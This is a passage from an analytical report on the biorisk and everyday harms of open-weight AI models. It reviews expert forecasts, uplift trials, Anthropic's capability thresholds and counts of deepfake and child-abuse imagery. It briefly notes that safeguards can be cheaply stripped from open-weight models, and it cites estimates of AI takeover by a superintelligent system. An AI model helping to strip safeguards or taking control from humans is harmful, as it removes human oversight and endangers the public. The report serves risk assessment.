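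The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the overall probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if AI systems reached certain capabilities. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% without assuming any of these capabilities. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Multiplying the increase of 1.2 percentage points by the minimum of 100,000 deaths gives at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

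Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' answers are taken literally, their median forecast should then have been 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different group of 77 forecasters in connection with a laboratory trial, their median forecast for a similar event was still 0.3%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the middle half of those forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The groups and definitions differed slightly, so the comparison is not exact. It still suggests that the experts in the original study had read too much into the test, which measures knowledge about laboratory work rather than the ability to do it.

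This method is limited because the forecasters have no similar event to learn from and the median hides deep disagreement among them. It also gives less independent support to Righetti's figures than it seems to, because he helped write the Forecasting Research Institute study and used the survey for his own inputs.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a rougher estimate specifically for open weights. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), he guesses that openly releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is relative to a world in which nobody openly releases such models and closed models have good safeguards.

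Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and supposes that open-weight models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or some contribution from deadlier outbreaks. He says the result is very uncertain and depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists, but he does not derive that number or the increase in probability from data. He understands the result to be similar to the estimates of experts in the field.

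He still does not conclude that releasing such models would be harmful overall. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at about 30%. He thinks open weights reduce that chance by letting researchers outside the AI companies study and retrain capable models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Without this benefit, he would consider the releases harmful, because he values the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the other advantages are worth that much.

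The size of the benefit is the least supported part of Greenblatt's conclusion. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill about 20% of humanity, or roughly 1.6 billion people. On that view, open weights would offset 100,000 deaths by reducing the expected toll by less than 0.01%. An effect that small is easy to believe but almost impossible to check, and an equally small effect in the other direction, such as from speeding up dangerous AI research, would reverse the conclusion. Greenblatt accepts that the question is difficult and does not campaign for such releases. He expects open weights to become harmful once models can substantially accelerate AI research or the development of new biological weapons.

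The three results, which span 1,200 to 100,000 deaths, measure different things, so they do not form a range for a single quantity. Righetti counted lone attackers and very small groups, the institute's forecasters considered larger epidemics with any human cause, and Greenblatt considered a whole class of open-weight models.

### Does help with one step matter if another is harder?

Sceptics reply that a lack of information seldom stops an attacker. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path. The attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. She argues that a model's answers alone are therefore weak evidence of the chance of a completed attack. But she does not dismiss the danger, as her team found that removing the safeguards from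 capable open-weight models was cheap and easy.

The bottleneck, the step at which most attackers fail, leaves the most room for uplift. As an invented example, suppose an attack has two independent steps. Half of all attackers can find a workable plan, and 0.1% can do the laboratory work, so 0.05% succeed. A model that gives everybody a workable plan doubles the success rate to 0.1%, and no further improvement in planning can raise it. A model that raised success in the laboratory to 10% would multiply the original rate by a hundred, to 5%.

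But removing the easier obstacle still doubles the expected number of successes, from five to ten if 10,000 people try, and from 0.0015 to 0.003 if three people try. So the bottleneck reply is convincing when few people try, but much less so when many do.

Help with one step of an attack may not add any successes if the steps are not independent. If everyone who can do the laboratory work can also find a plan without help, the model gives plans only to people who will fail in the laboratory anyway. It then adds no successes, even though a test of planning would show a large improvement.

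*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with language models. In physical laboratory work, however, the trial that Parry and colleagues describe found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025. When they asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which AI increased novices' success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the novices' gain.

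Time is one such obstacle. Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend a month on a biological weapon, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Yet the forecasts he used imply that 63% of successes among science and engineering graduates would come from those who persist for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate much, a model would have to help novices succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

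His model also shows the limit of the sceptical reply. If AI raises only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If it raises only their willingness to attack, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise together, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A bottleneck limits harm only if it stays narrow, and the same AI model might both help with several steps and encourage more people to attempt an attack.

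*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) concluded that studies of the subject were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. The computer-based and laboratory experiments have since improved the evidence on individual steps of an attack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that developers' reports and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible possibility. But evidence on complete attacks is still missing, and Guerra thinks their overall risk is very hard to test.

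Fraud has fewer difficult steps, so a small uplift is more likely to increase the final harm. But a fraudster with better messages still needs a way to receive and hide the money. If that is the bottleneck, a model that doubles the number of people deceived will not double the amount stolen.

### Independence, defence and substitution

The expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether attempts are independent, but the chance of at least one success does. In the opening example, suppose all 10,000 attackers follow the same plan from the same model, and there is a 0.02% chance that the plan works and all 10,000 attacks succeed. Otherwise, none do. The expected number of successes is still two, but the chance of any success falls from 86% to 0.02%.

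Real attempts lie between these extremes. People who use the same model may repeat its mistakes, and one security improvement can stop many attackers at once. Attacks also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. An estimate based on the average number of attempts could be far too low in a year when one attack inspires others.

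A calculation that holds defences constant will overstate the harm if defenders respond, for example if companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk of a large epidemic was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if governments made DNA screening compulsory and AI companies kept their leading models closed with strong protection against misuse, which would undo about nine tenths of the increase in risk from AI.

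An open-weight release rules out part of that package. The institute's summary does not show how much DNA screening would achieve without the closed models. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from later ones that can help invent new weapons. Screening also has to be in place before attackers acquire the model, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights while governments improve screening.

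An attacker who loses one tool may be able to substitute another. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths is for all open-weight models at the dangerous level combined, so it would be wrong to attribute the full number to each new release. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, he guessed that it would add about 2,000 expected deaths, and said the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only company releasing such models. The figure for gpt-oss is also lower partly because he gave only a 25% chance that the model had reached OpenAI's High level for biological and similar weapons.

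Attackers can switch weapons as well as models. Some of the people whom AI attracts to biology would otherwise have used guns or explosives, so the harm they would have done anyway must be subtracted from the total. This deduction is trivial if the attacker causes an epidemic. If the attempt fails, the model may even have saved lives, because a capable bomber spent months on fruitless laboratory work instead. But an attacker who fails with biology may switch weapons again. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years failing to make biological weapons, then turned to sarin gas, which it managed to produce.

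## Can a low average uplift hide a large effect on the most capable attackers?

A low average uplift can hide a large effect on the most capable attackers, because the average mostly reflects typical people, while a difficult attack depends on exceptional ones. The same average can also come from a model that helps beginners but not the people closest to succeeding. Trials could distinguish these cases, but the main ones of 2026 recruited novices, and the laboratory trial among them was too small to rule out a doubling of the novices' success rate.

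### How one average fits different outcomes

Suppose skill at some task follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult height. Statisticians measure distance from the average in standard deviations. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and only about 32 in a million are more than four above it. Now suppose an AI model improves everyone's skill by 0.2 standard deviations.

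| Skill the task requires, in standard deviations above average | People able to do it without the model, per million | With the model, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,700 | 211,900 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 22,800 | 35,900 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 2,560 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 32 | 72 | 2.3 |

The share of people who can do the easiest task rises from 15.9% to 21.2%, while the number who can do the hardest more than doubles. The bell curve thins out faster and faster towards the top, so a harder task has more people just short of the bar relative to those already above it. For high bars, the number of people above the bar grows by a factor of roughly e^(bar × shift), which is e^0.8, or about 2.2, for the last row.

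The larger ratio doesn't by itself mean more harm. The model adds 53,000 capable people per million in the first row and only 40 in the last, so the effect on total harm depends on how many of them would attack and how severe their attacks would be. The ratio grows with the bar because we assumed that skill follows a bell curve. If skill followed an exponential distribution, which thins out more slowly at the top, the same shift would multiply the number of capable people by 1.2 at every bar. Analysts do not know which shape fits the skills needed for a biological attack.

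The effect can be far larger if the model helps people unequally. Suppose it raises the skill of the top 1% by a full standard deviation and does nothing for anyone else. The average rises by 0.01 standard deviations, which no realistic trial would detect. But everyone who was at least three standard deviations above average can now do the hardest task, so the number of capable people rises from 32 to 1,350 per million.

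In the opposite case, the model raises the skill of everyone below average by 0.4 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by 0.2, as in the table, but nobody crosses even the lowest bar, because the most skilled people it helps end up only 0.4 above the old average. The average improvement alone could not distinguish this model from the one in the table.

### The laboratory trial of novices

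*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial for which Parry and colleagues collected forecasts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

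The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but nobody taught them the procedures. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The results are therefore about as consistent with models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters as with models multiplying it by two and a half.

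After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. But other results also suggest a benefit, and a modest one seems more likely than none. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without models.

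The trial's results make a very large uplift, such as a tenfold increase, unlikely for novices doing tasks like these with the models of mid-2025, but they do not rule out a doubling. The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Newer models may help more. The same models may also give more help to more practised users, since 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture for analysis, although much of the work depends on judging what cells look like.

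The trial offers even less evidence about the top of the skill range. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Exceptional novices were probably absent too. If one novice in a thousand could succeed with a model's advice, a group of 77 would have only a 7% chance of including such a person. The researchers found no clear differences in benefit by reasoning ability, earlier biology experience or experience with language models. However, they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people completed the harder tasks.

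### How large would a trial have to be?

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people they need is approximately:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power at the conventional 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people in each group. The total, about 4,600, is thirty times the number who took part in the laboratory trial.

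The trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough for the success rates they had planned for, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The observed rates were much lower, and at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its failure to find a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that models don't double novices' odds.

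A trial of skilled people could be much smaller than one of novices who almost always fail. By the formula above, about 80 people in each group would be enough to detect the doubling from 20% to 40% that Righetti assumed for laboratory biologists. Recruitment would be difficult, because 160 biologists with doctorates would have to leave their own work for weeks or months. Researchers would also need a harmless substitute task that is hard enough for experts to fail.

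### Trials of planning and computer work

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The effect was much larger than in the laboratory. The study had only 57 participants, but several of them answered many questions each.

The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. To assess the most capable attackers, an analyst would need to know how far ahead the experts would be with the same models, which remains unknown.

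A larger trial followed in July 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. Each participant wrote a plan for an imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. Some used only the internet, some used the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

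Amazon counted an uplift as material only if the average score on some measure rose by at least a tenth of the scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then added safeguards, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again.

The test could miss the kind of uneven effect described above. If one participant in twenty went from a worthless plan to a perfect one and nobody else improved, the average would rise by a twentieth of the scale, half the required amount. Amazon also deliberately excluded people with intermediate or advanced skills. Nobody carried out the plans, so a high score is an expert's prediction of success.

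*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers stop using the label "human uplift study" and instead name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. The main laboratory estimate would then be described as the effect of mid-2025 models on novices' success at a typical task, compared with internet access. Shortening this to "AI gives an uplift of 1.4" omits that the estimate is for novices, so it could be misread as applying to experts.

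### Separate thresholds for novices and experts

Anthropic's safety policy sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one.

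The two definitions differ in the weapon as well as the attacker, since CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 covers new ones. A trained microbiologist who wants to make a known weapon more quickly fits neither description well. The safeguards for CB-1 models would still apply to them, because Anthropic's filters screen requests from both novices and experts, a protection that open-weight models lack.

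A model can also provide a large uplift without reaching the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the safety report published with a release), *Claude Fable 5*, treated the company's Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models and acknowledged that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such help is compatible with falling short of CB-2 because a model can make an expert team much more effective without being able to replace its best member.

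According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of the policy's CB-2 wording referred to assistance for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification, not a change of substance. But a model can assist such a team more easily than it can replace one. Under the older wording, Anthropic would have found it harder to say that Mythos 5 significantly helps well-resourced attackers but stays below the threshold.

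Anthropic reached the same verdict of CB-1 but not CB-2 for Claude Opus 5 in July. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, experts who worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for help at the level of a world-leading expert.

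Anthropic also reports an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to defend crops against an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

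This suggests that a model can make up for much of a trained scientist's lack of specialised knowledge. But there were only five teams, and all of them used the model, so the exercise can't show how much of their performance came from it. The ratings have a similar weakness because they record experts' opinions of the model rather than comparing the experts' results with and without it.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2. It criticises Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for reporting no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. With so few ratings, a median of 2 leaves considerable doubt about what the most capable users could achieve.

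### Describing attackers more precisely

Labels such as "novice" and "expert" combine several differences between attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers. One developer, Magic, described a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others referred only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several did not describe an attacker. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions, although they cannot correct a wrong assumption after release.

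Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before testing a model, by choosing a level for each of six attributes.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts for existing services | Achieves what others thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution that retains knowledge when members leave |
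| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | More than six months |

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone. This person has access to a university laboratory and several months to work, but little money and little skill with AI. A model would add little to the researcher's knowledge of the field but might help with planning. Zhang therefore recommends testing this threat with trained biologists and long planning tasks. Even a large trial of undergraduates would be a poor substitute.

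The taxonomy makes it easier to see whom a trial leaves out, but an analyst would still have to estimate how many people fit each profile and how much a model helps them. The highest levels of the scale are also based on few historical cases, a limitation Zhang acknowledges with respect to money.

### Who gains most from a model?

A small uplift matters most for people who are already close to succeeding. In the example at the start of this section, everyone who cleared the highest bar only because of the model was already at least 3.8 standard deviations above average. A person of average skill would need an uplift twenty times as large to clear it. Skilled people may also use models better. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers, which novices often cannot do. Anthropic's testers similarly saw that people who knew how to challenge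 Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

On the other hand, Zhang points out that experts need only marginal help, whereas a novice may depend on a model for steps that an expert finds routine. An attacker who already has a 90% chance of success can gain at most ten percentage points. Experts are also few, and Righetti's estimates suggest that hardly any of them want to attack.

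Ratios alone can't settle the dispute. In an invented example, a model might raise the chance of success from 20% to 30% for each of ten skilled attackers, and from 0.01% to 0.1% for each of 1,000 novices. The novices' chance rises tenfold and the skilled attackers' only one and a half times, but the two groups add almost the same number of expected successes, 0.9 from the novices and one from the skilled attackers. If the model raised the novices' chance to 1% instead, they would add about ten expected successes, far more than the skilled group's one.

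Trained scientists who work outside their own speciality may gain more than either group. They know enough to use a model's advice and check some of it, but lack some knowledge that the model can provide. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill such gaps. The crop exercise and the biologists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 are consistent with this, though neither is strong evidence. Both the laboratory trial and Amazon's study excluded most such scientists, so a low average in those studies is weak evidence that models give them little help.

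Guerra, of RAND, thinks that safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state weapons programme. If she is right, releasing weights openly changes less for a state than for a small group with some training, which might otherwise have to get past a closed model's filters.

### What evidence would decide?

The most useful trial would recruit novices, scientists from neighbouring fields and specialists, and randomly give half of each group a model. All participants would do the same harmless laboratory work. The researchers would publish each group's results separately, including the spread within the group. They would also record how long the work took, since an expert who would have succeeded without the model may still finish in half the time with it.

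Such a trial would have to be large, because researchers need about four times as many participants to detect a difference in benefit between two equally large groups as to detect an average benefit of the same size. They could reduce this number somewhat by recording progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues did, because partial progress gives information about people who never finish.

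If specialists saved only a little time and scientists in neighbouring fields gained nothing, a low average among novices would be a reasonable guide to the whole population. If the success rate of scientists in neighbouring fields doubled while that of novices hardly moved, the existing trials would have tested the wrong people. If novices gained a lot, the concern would shift towards the number of potential attackers. Whatever the result, researchers would have to repeat the work as models improve. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and newer models were already in use when Hong and colleagues published it six months later.

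## What do the everyday harms of open generative models add up to?

Nobody can yet add these harms into a single total. The best data cover AI-generated sexual images, but they count images, reports and downloads rather than harm to people. Fraud and misleading content are less well documented, and analysts have no good way to tell how much of either comes from open-weight models. Everyday misuse could lead to catastrophe only if one harm made the next one worse. Several counts are rising, but they do not show that this is happening.

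The label "low-severity" fits many of these cases only in comparison with events that kill thousands. A girl suffers grave harm when her classmates share a fake nude picture of her, and so does a survivor of child abuse when somebody uses recordings of the abuse to generate new images.

### Intimate images of adults

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the tools that make deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures of identifiable people. People make these tools by fine-tuning an open-weight image model on photographs of one person, then post them for others to download. Most uploaders use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged.

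Researchers collected the records of every model variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a second sample, the researchers manually checked 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women, and the researchers found no sign that any of these people had consented.

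Not all of the Celebrity variants are tools for making sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These tags probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a variant was for.

The number of images is unknown because people run the variants on their own computers. To illustrate with invented rates, if each download led to ten sexual images on average, the total would be 149 million. If only one download in ten led to a single such image, the total would be 1.5 million. Nobody can say what share of all sexual deepfakes these images from open-weight models form, since people also make deepfakes with apps and closed services. Surveys about deepfakes don't help much. In one cited by Hawkins and colleagues, 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake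 of somebody connected with their school, but such students will rarely know which model made it.

The study's data also suggest that a new model can increase misuse even when it looks like a duplicate of existing ones. The company Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion came out. Flux produced better pictures and was cheaper to customise, but an assessor in July 2024 could have argued that it would add nothing, because people were already making deepfakes with Stable Diffusion. Uploads of Celebrity variants jumped in August and reached almost 2,400 in December, when 44% of the new Flux LoRA variants on Civitai depicted real people. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump, since the site and the fine-tuning methods were also becoming more popular.

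### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, publishes the most detailed counts. Its analysts recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025 and identified 4,586 (1%) as AI-generated, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. All 4,586 were realistic enough for UK law to treat them as photographs. Analysts placed 23% of the AI-generated images in the most severe legal category, compared with 15% of the others.

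Videos have increased much faster. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, with 65% in the most severe category. In the newest count, which covers only still images, IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

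The 1% figure is probably too low. Analysts used to recognise many synthetic images by their polished look, but by 2025 some were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. IWF says its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. They may therefore count an AI-generated image of an unfamiliar child as a photograph. IWF also can't count material that offenders keep to themselves.

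Casper and colleagues call modified open-weight models the most common tools for making this material, but they give no percentage. The IWF classifies images by severity and by the child's age and sex, not by the model used. Open-weight models therefore probably account for a large part of the total, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether the share is 40% or 90%.

Children's own reports are even harder to attribute. Report Remove, a helpline that IWF runs with the counselling service Childline, lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). These figures depend on the child's belief that the image is fake, and they include pictures altered with ordinary editing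 software. They are still useful because each report comes from an actual victim, whereas thousands of synthetic images may depict the same child.

### The Grok episode

In January 2026, Grok, the AI chatbot of Elon Musk's social network X, caused an outcry because users could instruct it to sexualise pictures of women and children. X then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of people wearing revealing clothes. Where the law forbids such pictures of real people, X would also prevent users from creating them with Grok. The British media regulator, Ofcom, welcomed the limits but continued its investigation, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its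 App Store.

Grok is a closed service, so keeping the weights private does not prevent this harm if the operator permits it. But X could change the rules for all users at once, which no developer can do for downloaded weights, and regulators and Apple had a company to pressure.

The scale of misuse on a closed service is also easier to estimate. The operator can search its own records, and outsiders can draw a random sample of the images that users post publicly. In an invented example, if users post a million images and 30 in a random sample of 1,000 are sexualised pictures of real people, the estimate is 30,000, with a margin of error of about 10,000. This would miss images that users never posted, and the reviewers would need a clear definition of "sexualised". Nobody can draw such a sample from images that people make privately at home.

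### Fraud and misleading content

Criminals use AI to write fraudulent messages and to clone voices, for instance that of a relative who urgently needs money. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but note that systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited. Victims can report how much they lost, but often cannot tell whether AI produced the message or voice, let alone which model. Official fraud totals therefore cannot be treated as totals for harm from AI.

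To estimate what open models add, an analyst has to multiply total losses by three uncertain shares:

added losses = total losses × share involving AI × share of those involving open models × share that would not have happened otherwise

The last share excludes money that criminals would have stolen anyway with a closed model or older methods. The table applies the formula to $1 billion of fraud, and all its figures are invented.

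| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses involving AI | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Of those, losses involving open models | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Of those, losses that would not have happened otherwise | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Added losses | $2.5 million | $30 million | $180 million |

None of the individual ranges is very wide, but together they produce a seventyfold difference. To narrow it, investigators would have to recover evidence of the tools from the criminals themselves, for example from seized computers, rather than rely on better statistics for total fraud.

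Information pollution has no agreed measure. An analyst could count fake articles, but most may have no readers. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. These experiments show what the technology can do but don't measure how much it has changed public opinion.

One effect of this pollution is what IWF calls the "deepfake defence", in which people accused of abusing children claim that genuine recordings are AI-generated. Courts could record how often defendants make this claim and how often it succeeds. These counts would measure lost trust better than the number of fakes in circulation, because a single well-known fake might make many genuine recordings easier to dispute.

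### What a sum would require

Adding up these harms first requires a common unit, and the choice of unit matters even within one organisation's data. Reports to IWF containing realistic AI-generated material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But the number of images and videos rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from that percentage, on the assumption that IWF counted the same way in both years.

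| What IWF counts | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | down about 35% |

So a headline about 2025 could truthfully report either a 265-fold increase or a fall of a third. In the combined total, a video counts the same as a photograph, although it may contain thousands of frames. None of these units can be added to money lost in fraud. An analyst could convert everything into money or years of healthy life, but would have to judge how bad it is to be the subject of a fake nude picture, which reasonable people will disagree about.

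Counts of these harms can also overlap. If a criminal generates a sexual picture of a 15-year-old and uses it to extort money, the case might appear in the figures for intimate images, abuse material and blackmail. Download figures can also count the same person repeatedly, since one person can download fifty model variants. Counting victims avoids some of this repetition, but investigators often cannot identify the people depicted.

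The analyst also has to estimate what would have happened without open models. For sexual fakes, that means guessing how many people would have made them with photo-editing software. For abuse material, known AI-generated content is a small part of the existing problem. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, 20,300 more than in 2024, according to The Independent. Reports with identified AI-generated material grew by 298, about 1.5% of that increase. The true share is higher if IWF analysts mistook synthetic images for photographs.

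But subtracting the images attributable to older tools still leaves some harm to past victims of abuse. The IWF finds that offenders often train models on images of real victims and generate new pictures of them. A survivor whose images have been online for years may still suffer from every new one. The IWF also warns that viewing such material can increase the risk that a person will abuse a child. An assessment would have to include any additional abuse, which a count of images does not measure.

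A full sum would also include the burden on people who never used a model. Desmarais reported in *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026) that investigators find it increasingly difficult to tell synthetic images from photographs. The difference matters because a photograph may show a child who still needs rescuing. If checking took an extra ten minutes per image, an invented figure, the 449,298 images that IWF recorded in 2025 would take about 75,000 hours, or a year's work for 47 investigators. The 4,586 AI-generated images alone would take less than 800 hours, but investigators cannot know in advance which ones those are. Most of the extra time would go to checking genuine photographs, so the burden could be large even if synthetic images remained rare.

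Moderators on social networks face a similar burden, and families face a much smaller one. The UK's National Crime Agency and IWF now encourage parents not to post pictures of their children publicly, according to Free Press Journal. Each family gives up very little by following this advice, but it applies to millions of families.

### Adding up or compounding?

A large total of everyday harms is serious in itself, but some researchers worry that it could also lead to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. A decisive risk is that of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh compares the second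 kind to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can alter the climate irreversibly.

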